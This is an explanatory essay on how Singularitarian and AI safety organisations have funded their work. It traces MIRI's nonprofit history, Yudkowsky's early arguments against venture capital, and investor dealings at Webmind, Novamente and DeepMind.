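# Founding a company or staying in a nonprofit: what Singularitarian and AI safety researchers earn, and how their organisations are funded

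## Who the Singularitarians were, and how nonprofits and companies raise money

The Singularitarians were a loose group of programmers and futurists who, from about 2000, wanted to create a greater-than-human intelligence and to make its arrival, which they called the Singularity, turn out well. This work takes years and brings in no income at first, so anyone who does it full-time needs donors or investors. The Singularitarians therefore had to choose early on between a charity and a company. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have faced the same choice ever since.

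Mark Plus, a futurist writer, coined the word "Singularitarian" in the early 1990s for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and works to that end". He put rough numbers on the activism he wanted, with 25 percent for helping when a chance came along, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for planning and creating them. He regarded the label as a personal decision, so nobody had to join anything. Gordon Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ*, traced the group to the transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology. Singularitarians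 differed in working only on the technologies that led to the Singularity and leaving other problems for afterwards.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, use the gain to redesign itself again, and continue until it surpasses its makers. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named the best existing example as Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and chip design. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise destroy humanity first. In January 2000 he thought that only a whole industry could move so fast, helped by volunteers writing open-source code, which anyone may use and change. By September he thought a small private team might manage it. Both plans needed money to pay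 programmers and, eventually, to rent a supercomputer.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its tax filings up to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards humans. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after it received its tax exemption. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky said the institute's long-term plan was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI of greater than human intelligence.

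The founders first wanted to get there as quickly as possible. Malo Bourgon, the institute's current chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that they assumed a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make an AI friendly, he concluded that he had been completely wrong about this. Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match human values. From 2006 it also spent years building an audience through Yudkowsky's blog posts, the LessWrong website that grew out of them, and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

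In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches about new technologies, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that the public would not confuse the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) defended the bland new name by citing market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. MIRI has remained a charity throughout, although it first set out to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as it could and now campaigns against anyone building it. It holds that the only reasonable response to the risk of human extinction is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment.

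Most later AI safety researchers do not call themselves Singularitarians. This history still includes the people who built OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as well as the people who run today's safety nonprofits, because they faced the same choice as the institute's founders.

### A dollar given and a dollar invested

A nonprofit is a corporation that typically has no shareholders and may not hand its assets to the people who control it. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that nonprofit status in the US is a matter of state law. MIRI is also a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. To qualify, an organisation must work for an approved purpose, such as science or education. In return, it generally pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts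 from their taxable income.

Suppose a donor who pays tax at 30 percent gives such a charity one dollar and can deduct the whole gift. The gift costs the donor 70 cents, while the charity receives the full dollar, which it might spend on a researcher's salary. The donor gets no share in the charity and no claim on anything the researcher discovers. Once the dollar is spent, the charity must persuade this donor or another one to give again next year. It can build up a reserve and live partly on the returns, but only if donors give more than it currently needs.

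An investor's money can pay the same salary, but the investor gets equity in return, a share in the ownership of the company. Say an investor pays $1 million for a fifth of a new firm. If the firm finds customers, it pays next year's salaries with their money and can spend whatever remains on more research without asking for donations. If a buyer later pays $100 million for the whole firm, and the firm has issued no more shares, the investor receives $20 million and the founders and staff who own the rest divide $80 million. If the firm fails, the investor loses the $1 million.

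Venture capital comes from funds that buy equity in many young companies and rely on a few very large successes to pay for the failures. Founders and investors can turn their equity into cash at an exit, when the company is sold or listed on a stock market, so until then a founder's fortune is mostly unrealised.

A company can raise far more than a charity when investors foresee a product, because they expect to make a profit. Investors have no reason to fund work that nobody expects to lead to a product, such as much of the mathematics of alignment, but donors still might.

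Founders who want to raise money from investors and write a mission into the company's charter can set up a public benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in the charter. It has owners, sells shares and may pay dividends, and donors can't claim a charitable deduction for gifts to it. In California, "public benefit corporation" can also mean an ordinary charitable nonprofit, as it does in the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Revenue Generating Activities of Charitable Organizations*. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are for-profit PBCs.

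### What a charity may and may not do

A charitable nonprofit can charge for its work and license its inventions as well as accept gifts, and in some cases its researchers can profit personally from an invention. Adler & Colvin, whose guide cites rulings up to 2003, give the example of a university that develops a medical device, publishes the research and patents the technology. The university and its principal researcher can each collect a royalty on every unit a manufacturer sells, provided that the research serves the public.

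Fees for advice are harder to reconcile with charitable status. In one ruling, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepted as charitable an organisation that helped other charities manage their investments, where fees covered less than 15 percent of its costs and grants paid most of the rest. In another, it held that providing consulting to charities for fees that covered its full cost was not a charitable activity. A charity may still run a business unrelated to its purpose, but it pays ordinary corporate tax on the profit and risks losing its tax exemption if the business grows too large.

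By August 2011, the Singularity Institute's Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and was starting to turn a profit, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). When a charity sells an asset like this, the charity keeps the proceeds. Its founders have no ownership stake to sell.

A charity may also own all or part of a company. The law firm Partridge Snow & Hahn, in *Key Considerations for Creating a For-Profit Subsidiary of a Public Charity*, describes taxable subsidiaries as a growing trend among nonprofits that do not want to depend on donations alone. Unlike its parent, the subsidiary can sell shares to outsiders. OpenAI is the best-known case, and the charity that controls it has a 26 percent stake, according to Jones in *Enterprise Foundations*. Eldar and Orberg (2026) argue that legal reforms should focus less on a nonprofit's independence from donors or founders and more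 on its independence from investors in the subsidiary. A spin-off is a looser arrangement, in which a new company grows out of a nonprofit's research, staff or software, and the nonprofit may or may not hold shares in it.

A charity has no owners, so it cannot sell shares in itself. It also may not pass its earnings to insiders, which lawyers call private inurement. An insider is anyone with enough control or influence to steer the charity's money towards private ends, whatever their job title. The charity may pay insiders a salary, but only a reasonable one.

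The penalties fall mainly on the individual. At the rates given in the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), a director who receives $500,000 a year for work worth $300,000 owes a 25 percent tax on the excess $200,000, or $50,000, and a further $400,000 if nobody corrects the overpayment in time. A manager who knowingly approved it can owe up to $20,000, and the IRS can take away the charity's exemption. The charity may also owe a 21 percent tax on what it pays certain employees above $1 million, even if the pay is reasonable. A charity can still pay its researchers well, but it has no equity to offer them, and equity is how people at successful companies become rich.

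Charity status also restricts political activity. A 501(c)(3) organisation may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities, and may not support or oppose candidates for office at all. If it breaks these rules, it can lose its tax exemption, which a company doesn't have in the first place. MIRI now wants governments to halt the race to smarter-than-human AI, but Bourgon acknowledged that its charity status somewhat limits its policy work and that it relies on allied organisations with more freedom to campaign.

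### Two meanings of "earn more"

"Earning more" by founding a company can mean that the researcher receives more in salary and equity, or that the mission gains more money and influence, regardless of who receives the money.

Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 cites the case of Eric S. Raymond, a programmer and leading advocate of open-source software who sat on the board of VA Linux, which sold computers running the free operating system Linux. When the company listed on the stock market in late 1999, his 0.3 percent stake was worth $36 million. The open-source movement had no claim on that money. A Singularitarian who spent three years building such a company could get rich but delay the seed AI by three years. A colleague who spent those years raising $36 million in donations would have earned only a salary, but the institute could then have hired full-time development teams. Yudkowsky thought that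 would take on the order of $10 million, and he wanted $100 million or more to be sure of finishing the project.

A researcher who gets rich can still help the cause by giving the money away, and Yudkowsky had some hope that this would happen. He thought many Singularitarians would serve the cause better if they were "filthy rich", and he imagined side companies that would sell technical support for the institute's free software. But he doubted that the stock prices of the day would last, and he warned that a group that let such ventures distract it would probably fail and end up with nothing. He meant to keep the institute itself away from venture capitalists, who he expected would insist on owning the code.

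## Why the Singularity Institute's founder argued against venture capital

Yudkowsky first argued against venture capital in *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before the Singularity Institute existed. He returned to the subject on 4 January 2002 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists. A start-up veteran posting as Reason (2002) asked in *RE: rambling question on AI* why an AI company could not have something on sale within six months. Yudkowsky (2002) replied under the same subject line that a product that sold well could easily do more harm than one that failed.

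In between, Yudkowsky had abandoned much of the plan in favour of a small private team. According to Timelines Wiki, the notice marking large parts of the plan as obsolete dates from 1 September 2000. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now believed. He still had a low opinion of investors, but for different reasons.

### Too little time for a company

Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that founding a company takes effort, venture capital and acceptance of a 90 percent chance of failure, "but mostly time". Even if the company succeeded, its founders would have to run it until it went public before they could start on the seed AI. He thought the planet would probably "have fried" by then.

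He based the deadline on what he called CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, the year a technology would arrive if progress kept its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. He put AI at 2020 and thought nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010. Without a special effort, nanotechnology weapons would arrive about ten years before AI, so he set 2010 as the target for AI. A founder who spent six years on a company would have had four left to meet that target.

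In 2002 Yudkowsky raised his estimate of the failure rate to 95 percent, without giving a source for either figure. He wrote that a very good idea would have at most a 50 percent chance of success. Reason, who was by then on "potential failure #3", answered that good ideas would also fail 95 percent of the time, because success depended largely on luck. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, saying that he had meant 50 percent as a theoretical maximum and had no idea in mind that would reach it.

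He also wrote that he would be more inclined to start a company if he still expected the Singularity in 2030, as he had when he first took up the subject. There would then be time to take the company public, sell the stock and put the money into a private operating foundation, a kind of charity that runs its own projects. If the company failed, there would be time to try again with a nonprofit.

A rough calculation shows how much the date mattered. Suppose each attempt at a company takes five years and has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. A founder with ten years can make two attempts, with a 19 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Thirty years allows six attempts and raises the chance to 47 percent. If only one company in twenty succeeds, the chances are 10 and 26 percent.

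Nobody had built a seed AI or nanotechnology weapons by 2010, and 2030, the date Yudkowsky had abandoned, would have been a better basis for planning. VA Linux, the company that made Eric Raymond rich on paper, went public six years after it was founded. A Singularitarian who started a company in 2000 and did as well would have had money by 2006, without missing the race that Yudkowsky feared losing. But the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003, and someone busy with customers might have come to it later or not at all.

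Yudkowsky also assumed that a company would be slow and a charity could start work at once, but the charity turned out to be slow too. He estimated that full-time development teams would take something like $10 million. In the winter of 2005–06, more than five years after its founding, the institute ran a fundraiser in which the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000. A later AI nonprofit, OpenAI, raised much more, taking in about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. That was within the $100 million to $1 billion that Yudkowsky thought "should definitely" be enough to reach the Singularity, but OpenAI found that it wasn't enough and turned to investors.

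### Investors' demands on code and control

In 2000 Yudkowsky argued that keeping code proprietary for an investor would leave a project with fewer programmers. A company that kept its code secret might have ten full-time developers, while an open project might have one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers. He thought the company would probably be worse off, because he believed a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to write. The Singularitarians also wanted to end "the human condition" and saw any profit as a pleasant side effect, and he doubted that a venture capitalist would accept that, however good the returns looked.

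The argument about volunteers stopped mattering much within the year, because the institute decided on a private team and would then have lost very little if an investor had demanded closed code. Its remaining open-source project was Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky hoped would make AI easier to write. The institute launched Flare in July 2001, was still looking for volunteer coders in January 2002, and cancelled the project in 2003 without having properly tested Yudkowsky's ratio of a thousand volunteers to one employee.

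Investors were already backing companies built on open-source software. VA Linux Systems' *Schedule 14A* (2000), a filing for its shareholders, lists funds run by the venture capital firm Sequoia as owning 9 percent of the company and the chipmaker Intel as owning 6.7 percent. But VA Linux sold computers, so it could give away the software without giving away its product. In 2001 it left the hardware business, and that August it announced that it would sell proprietary add-ons to SourceForge, its website for hosting open-source projects. Raymond (2001), in *VA going proprietary?*, defended this as a change of tactics rather than strategy, and attributed it to a disconnect inside the company's big corporate customers. Yudkowsky was wrong to think that investors would refuse open code from the start, but he was closer to right about what a company does with its code when it runs short of revenue.

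By January 2002, Yudkowsky was mainly worried about investors' voting power. He wrote that perhaps the largest reason for making the institute a nonprofit was that general intelligence is one of the most complicated things in the world. He expected an investor with voting control to tell the team to simplify it so that it could ship in six months, and he thought a team could produce only a toy in that time, "totally off the development path". This is a better objection than the one about volunteers because it applies to secret code as much as to open code, but it depends on how many votes the investor gets, which founders can negotiate.

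Investors can also put pressure on a company without a vote. Raymond had joined the VA Linux board as what he called its official corporate conscience. In February 2001 the board told the chief executive, Larry Augustin, to cut a quarter of the staff. *When Times Get Hard* (Raymond, 2001) explains how the market forced the decision. A company that misses its targets has to show investors that it is raising its profit per employee, and the fastest way to do so is to lay people off. If it refuses, it can no longer raise money by selling shares, its customers get scared and leave, and it runs out of cash. Some of the people who lost their jobs were Raymond's friends, but he agreed to the cuts because he thought the company would otherwise fail.

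Yudkowsky underestimated investors' willingness to fund a company with a mission in its charter. They have since put billions of dollars into public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. He could not have offered them this legal form, since no US state had a for-profit form of this kind until 2010. How far investors will tolerate the mission once it starts to cost them money is a separate question.

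### Products that take over the company

Reason objected that in ordinary software, five developers with four months and a quarter of a million dollars can write a program that retails for half a million. This is usually a compromise version, and the full vision takes a few more years of releases. Reason asked what made AI so different that a team could not do the same. The product did not even have to be an AI. A start-up could hire out its staff as consultants, license a useful component to other AI ventures, publish a book or sell a newsletter. Reason added that a sideline could not have been all that destructive if its revenue kept the company afloat.

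Yudkowsky answered that if AI were no harder than a programming task, someone would have finished it by the early 1990s. He had half a dozen good ideas for companies, all unrelated to AI, but he did not dare to try them because he feared the "interim product" would become the company.

If the company's product were bad, the founders would lose a year or two and go back to AI. If it were good, customers would ask for new features, and the founders would hire people to write them, who would need managers and salaries. Each step would make sense for the business, but after five years nobody would be working on AI, even though nobody had decided to give it up. Yudkowsky supported the claim mainly from his own life. He wrote that working directly on the Singularity was the only thing that had got him anywhere, and estimated that he had lost about two years since the age of sixteen to projects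 that seemed practical at the time. One young man's experience is weak evidence about companies, and neither he nor Reason named an AI firm that had drifted away from AI in this way. Safety companies that sell products have only recently begun to provide examples.

Yudkowsky was willing to let the institute sell products, as long as they were true spin-offs of its core project. The next morning he told another member of the list that the institute could use the revenue and that the tax rules for nonprofits allowed it.

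The difference is whether the AI or the product comes first. Suppose a team building a seed AI writes an intelligent debugger, a program that finds mistakes in other programs, because the AI needs one. The team can then hand the debugger to new programmers, who improve and sell it while the original team carries on with the AI. If the team instead writes the same debugger because an investor wants something to sell, its best people are working on the debugger and have no AI project to go back to.

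This rule is hard for a young organisation to follow, because its core project must first advance enough to produce something people will buy. Reason thought that any project must have saleable by-products, and gave the example of non-stick frying pans from the space programme, although shops were selling non-stick pans before NASA existed. Yudkowsky conceded that he could think of comparatively quick routes to a spin-off, but none that was quick by the standards of an average programming project. Until it has a product to sell, the organisation needs somebody else to pay the salaries, and he was counting on donors. The rule also assumes a staff large enough to divide, but in 2000 he expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers. When only one person understands a program, that person cannot simply hand it to strangers and leave.

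Yudkowsky knew that donors can also divert a project from its goals. Most foundations have narrow purposes and pay for specific projects, so he expected that the institute might end up doing low-priority work because someone was willing to fund it. His example was a "Teacher AI" that would teach children mathematics. He wanted to build one, and far more foundations would fund it than would fund a general AI. But he called it a last resort, because it would take away research talent, delay the first release and make failure considerably more likely. His complaint about the interim product was very similar. Investors may have worried him more because a successful product keeps bringing in money after a grant would have run out.

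The institute later had a sideline of its own, the Singularity Summit, a conference it sold in 2012. Joshua Fox, a commentator who welcomed the sale, said the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute. About four months later, the institute announced that it would do less outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of friendly AI. So a charity without investors can also spend years on something outside its main purpose. It may find it easier to give up such a project, because it has no shareholders who would miss the profit.

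By 2004 Yudkowsky had a version of the argument that didn't depend on a product or a deadline. Justin Corwin had written an essay on how to present the economic value of AI to investors. Yudkowsky (2004) replied on SL4, another transhumanist mailing list, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that people's thinking drifts towards the questions they have to answer. Venture capitalists ask founders whether AI can make money, not whether humanity will survive it. After enough of these meetings, he argued, a founder has many clever arguments about profit and has lost track of the danger.

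Yudkowsky thought Corwin's essay was an example of this. It described a long period in which slowly improving AI would earn money, but left out the possibility that an AI might start to redesign itself, which could end that period almost immediately. Corwin had also said that safety should be discussed separately. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can add safety to a finished plan, because someone who cares about it would have made a different plan from the start.

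In this form of the argument, the damage begins while the founder is still asking for money, but the same must be true of a charity. Yudkowsky himself remarked that anyone who wants funding will argue that their effort is the best, when what matters is whether it is good enough. The institute had to make that case for itself to donors every year. Corwin doubted that a few people with no money could solve AI. He was right about the money, since the organisations behind today's leading models have all spent far more than the institute ever raised.

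### Wealth as a side effect

Yudkowsky hoped Singularitarians would become "filthy rich", and he described in some detail how. The institute would give away Flare and Aicore, its planned AI architecture, and an industry would grow up around them. One company, which he called Crimson Headgear Inc. after the Linux firm Red Hat, would sell CDs and technical support for Flare. Others would train Flare programmers, certify them or find them jobs. Applications such as the Teacher AI could be closed-source, because his rule about open code covered only projects that led directly to the Singularity. When the new companies went public, the best-known contributors would sit on their boards and lesser ones would get shares early.

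All of this depended on many programmers adopting Flare and Aicore. Once the institute cancelled Flare, Crimson Headgear had nothing to support.

Raymond was the model for the board seats. In *Surprised By Wealth*, Raymond (1999) described the night of the listing. Augustin had given Raymond 150,000 shares because programmers trusted him, and Raymond was writing code at home when he received an email of congratulations. At $274 a share, his stake was worth about $41 million. Two hours later the shares closed at $239, and his stake was worth $36 million. As a director, he could not sell any of his shares for six months.

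By the time the six-month lockup ended in June 2000, the share price had fallen almost continuously since the first day, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *End of Lockup Period for VA Linux Doesn’t Feel Too Liberating*. Raymond's stake was then worth about $5.5 million, according to Workbench's *Eric S. Raymond, Bazaar Financial Advisor*, a blog post scornful of his business sense. In the autumn of 2000 he held 162,952 shares, but VA Linux still had the right to buy back 81,250 of them. That right lapsed over time, so in June he could probably have sold no more than about half his shares, for less than $3 million.

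According to the blog, the reports that directors must file show no sales by Raymond. He left the board in April 2002, when his shares were worth $195,000, less than 1 percent of their first-day value. Proffitt (2002), in *ESR Quietly Departs VA Software Board of Directors*, quotes him as saying that Augustin had wanted people with operating experience. Yudkowsky had doubted that the stock prices of the time would last five years, and this one did not last a year. He had also expected such people to become "reasonably rich" even at sane prices, but Raymond did not, at least not from these shares.

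The open-source movement might not have received much of the money either. On the night of the listing, Raymond wrote that he would give when he chose and to causes he chose, including programming projects, free speech, gun rights and perhaps Tibet. He added that he would permanently blacklist anyone who asked him for a donation, however noble the cause. A Singularitarian with $36 million could also have spent it on something else.

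Yudkowsky correctly predicted that Silicon Valley millionaires would become the institute's main source of funds in the long run. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an important donor for about ten years. In the winter of 2010–11 Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found Skype, joined another donor in matching gifts up to $125,000. Neither Thiel nor Tallinn had made his fortune in an industry that the Singularitarians had started.

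## How venture capital pays for AI research, and what investors get in return

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn both gave money to the Singularity Institute and bought shares in DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build general AI. According to Business Insider, Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, more than twenty times the matching gifts he had offered the institute in 2005–06. Investors who put in that much negotiate for rights that protect their money.

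### From the first payment to the exit

Investors begin with due diligence. They check the founders' records, ask outside experts whether the technology can work, and estimate how many customers would pay for it. With a research company, the experts may say that nobody knows yet whether the technology can work.

If the investors are still interested, they agree on a price with the founders. Suppose a fund offers an AI company $5 million, and both sides agree that the company will be worth $25 million once it has the money. The company issues new shares that give the fund 20 percent ownership, and the founders and staff keep the other 80 percent.

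Twenty researchers who cost $250,000 a year each would use up the $5 million in a year, so the company soon has to raise more. Investors like to pay in stages, because they can stop if the research goes badly. Each time the company issues new shares, the existing owners hold a smaller percentage of it, which investors call dilution. In this invented example, the company sells 20 percent of itself in each of four rounds:

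| Round | Money raised | Company's value afterwards | Founders and staff | First fund | Later investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $25 million | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | $20 million | $100 million | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | $80 million | $400 million | 51% | 13% | 36% |
| 4 | $200 million | $1 billion | 41% | 10% | 49% |

The founders and staff now hold shares worth $410 million on paper (41 percent of $1 billion), up from $20 million (80 percent of $25 million), but they no longer own most of the company.

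Founders can take venture capital without losing control of their company. A fund usually asks for a seat on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive, and for a veto over decisions such as selling the company. Founders can bargain over these terms, and might keep the right to appoint most of the directors or give their own shares ten votes each.

Venture funds also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to take their money back before the founders and staff get anything. The company in the table has raised $305 million. If the research disappoints and a buyer offers $300 million, the investors can take all of it, and the founders and staff, who own 41 percent, get nothing. If a buyer offers $3 billion, the investors do better by taking their percentages, and the founders and staff get about $1.2 billion. So founders who have raised a lot of money have their own reason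 to turn down a modest offer and risk waiting for a larger one, whatever their investors want.

The fund gets its cash at the exit, when the company is listed on a stock market or sold. After a listing, founders can stay in charge if their shares carry enough votes. If they sell the whole company, they lose their voting rights and keep only as much independence as the buyer agrees to.

### Why funds look for very large companies

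Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money. Pension funds, universities and rich families typically commit it for about ten years, and they expect a high return because they can't easily withdraw it and may lose it.

An illustrative $100 million fund that must return $300 million over ten years has to grow by about 11.6 percent a year. It makes 20 investments of $5 million each. If only one succeeds and the fund holds 10 percent of it at the exit, that company must be worth $3 billion. If it is worth $1 billion, the fund gets $100 million and only breaks even.

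Suppose a founder could build either of two companies. The first would sell a tool that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and would have an even chance of selling for $100 million. The second would train ever larger models, and would have a 3 percent chance of reaching $5 billion. Either would be worth nothing if it failed. If the fund held 10 percent at the exit, it would get an average of $5 million from the testing company, which is what it paid, and $15 million from the model company. The testing company might never need another funding round, which would let the fund keep its original 20 percent, but the fund would still get only $10 million on average.

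Twenty companies like the second would bring in $300 million on average, which is what the fund needs, but there is a 54 percent chance that all twenty would fail. Even a fund manager who cares about safety has to make the $300 million, and the calculation counts harm that the models might do to people outside the company only if lawsuits or lost customers would lower the price at the exit.

### The 2007 argument over research risk

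In November 2007 Richard Loosemore and J. Andrew Rogers argued on the AGI mailing list about whether venture capital could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Loosemore, who had his own approach to AGI, accepted that most venture capitalists want technology they already know will work. He thought no AGI project could offer this, because no prototype could show that the finished system would be intelligent, and that investors would have to accept this last research risk or do without AGI. During the dot-com boom, he had seen some investors fund projects without knowing whether they were feasible.

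Rogers replied that investors "are helping you make money, not solve AGI", and that it was the founder's job to convince them. He thought AGI suited angels, wealthy people who invest their own money, better than funds, because an angel can accept terrible odds for any reason, while a fund's backers may sue its managers for skimping on due diligence. He said founders should also want that scrutiny, because an investor who hands over money on a whim may later use the same poor judgement to direct the company. He suggested that anyone clever enough to build AGI could first solve an easier problem in computer science, sell the result, and use the money and reputation to fund AGI without having to satisfy investors.

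Rogers also dismissed Loosemore's claim about prototypes, saying that anyone who understood the problem well enough to make that claim could already build an AGI. That doesn't follow, since a drug company can know that only a full clinical trial will show whether a drug works without knowing how to make an effective drug. But Loosemore's claim gives an investor no reason to choose his project over any other whose results nobody can predict.

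### Webmind, Novamente and Adaptive AI

Investors had already backed one AGI company that had no convincing prototype. Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics, computer science and psychology, started Webmind with five co-founders to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, and a week later Goertzel described in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) how it had raised and lost its money.

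Webmind's first money came from a co-founder's family in early 1998 and lasted about three months. Then a *Wall Street Journal* columnist wrote about the company, and wealthy readers sent enough to keep it going for another half-year. A friend's loan kept it running until early 1999, when a small Chicago venture firm invested. One of the firm's partners was a friend of the co-founder's brother-in-law. A partner also raised money from others by calling Webmind "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since they would either get rich or have an interesting swindle to tell people about.

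Rogers was right that individuals would take this kind of bet before funds did, but some funds took it too, as Loosemore said they would, at least during a stock market bubble. Goertzel says few of the investors understood the software and most invested because the founders seemed clever. At one point the Chicago firm wanted to invest more than Webmind would accept.

The research took much longer than he had expected. Webmind grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil, and rewrote the core of its AI from scratch. At the start of 2001 the program had all its planned parts and more than 750,000 lines of code, but it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it much. By then the market had crashed. An overseas media company negotiated for eight months and then withdrew. Part of a replacement round fell through after a minor scandal about one of the investors, and the people who might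 have rescued Webmind had become sceptical or were short of money.

Goertzel later thought that in 1998 he should have asked for five years of funding, which designers of new computer chips sometimes get. That would have funded the company past the crash, but investors would have had to give up the right to stop paying.

The stock market also influenced what Webmind sold. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June 2001 appeal for investment in his next company, Goertzel wrote that Webmind had "never had a credible business model". It started with software for predicting financial markets. In 1999 it turned to tools for sorting text on the internet, partly because investors valued financial funds at twice their earnings and internet companies at "infinity times earnings". In an earlier account, Goertzel gave another reason, that almost nobody believed the predictions. The change meant that Webmind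 was selling to internet companies shortly before many of them stopped buying.

Webmind's owners and creditors still had a claim on its research after the company failed. Goertzel expected Andy Siciliano, Webmind's former chief executive, and a large firm to buy its designs and code out of bankruptcy. Goertzel's new company wanted to use the designs, which were based largely on his theories, so he agreed to give the buyers a percentage of the new company. A researcher who takes venture capital may have to give up part of a later company to continue the work if the first one fails.

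Goertzel then proposed a company that would analyse gene and protein data and spend its profits on AGI, an approach close to what Rogers would later recommend. He asked for $1 million and forecast sales of $20 million to $80 million in 2003. But in December 2004 he reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Research* that Novamente, his successor to the Webmind project, had found no significant research funding. It relied on income from small businesses that sold parts of the system for narrow tasks, which he called "not the right way to build a thinking machine". A nonprofit connected with the project was asking for $80,000 in donations.

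In 2010 Goertzel estimated that his team had built perhaps 40 percent of the design since 2001. He said they had chosen those parts largely because Novamente's customers could use them. He thought 33 people could build an AI with the abilities of a toddler in about five years for $25 million. He had spoken to several people who could afford this, but none had enough confidence in the project. He decided he needed a demonstration that would startle people as Sputnik had.

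Peter Voss, another AGI entrepreneur, used the income from a business that automated phone calls to fund a separate research company. He told Emerj, a publication about AI in business, that there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". Programming human knowledge into a system by hand gives good results sooner and more cheaply than building a system that can learn anything. Justin Corwin's 2004 essay for investors, which Yudkowsky attacked, was meant to help Voss's company. Yudkowsky bet that the essay would not bring in much money.

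Both men kept their research going by selling something easier, as Rogers suggested, but the products took time and influenced some of the research. More money might not have helped. Today's leading models came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, a different approach from Goertzel's. With $25 million, he might only have found out sooner that his design didn't work.

### DeepMind's investors and its sale to Google

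DeepMind raised its first £2 million in February 2011, months after Goertzel had asked for $25 million. It raised another £15 million around the end of that year and £25 million in 2013, according to Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post based on company records. Few venture capitalists would consider a company with DeepMind's ambitions and no business plan. Hassabis spent a year preparing for a party at Thiel's house, where he won Thiel over by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess.

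Thiel liked investing in DeepMind partly because few others would have. By late 2012 he had stopped because he found it too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Tallinn's fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up owning about 1 percent of DeepMind.

Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, held 27 percent of DeepMind's shares when Google bought the company in January 2014, according to company records cited in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* described the fund as a small investor. The three founders together held 31 percent, including 21 percent held by Hassabis, who had started with 80 percent.

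In 2002, Yudkowsky had feared that investors would use their votes to simplify the research. DeepMind's founders, however, accepted a large investment and kept control of their board. Founders Fund had a seat, but a DeepMind spokesperson said the founders always held a majority. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to leave it in London.

At a price of £400 million for DeepMind, the fund's shares were worth about £109 million. Even if the fund had supplied all of the £42 million that DeepMind raised, it would have got back more than two and a half times its money. It probably did much better, since other investors supplied part of that money.

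The founders had the votes to refuse the sale, but they were struggling to pay for the research. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, according to the LessWrong review, but he disliked spending so much time on fundraising. Google could also offer computing power and salaries that a start-up could not match. In 2015 DeepMind lost £54.3 million, more than it had raised from investors as an independent company, and Google covered the loss. DeepMind's staff grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500.

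In return, the founders gave up their board majority. They spent years trying to negotiate more independence from Google, with proposals including a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-like legal structure. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

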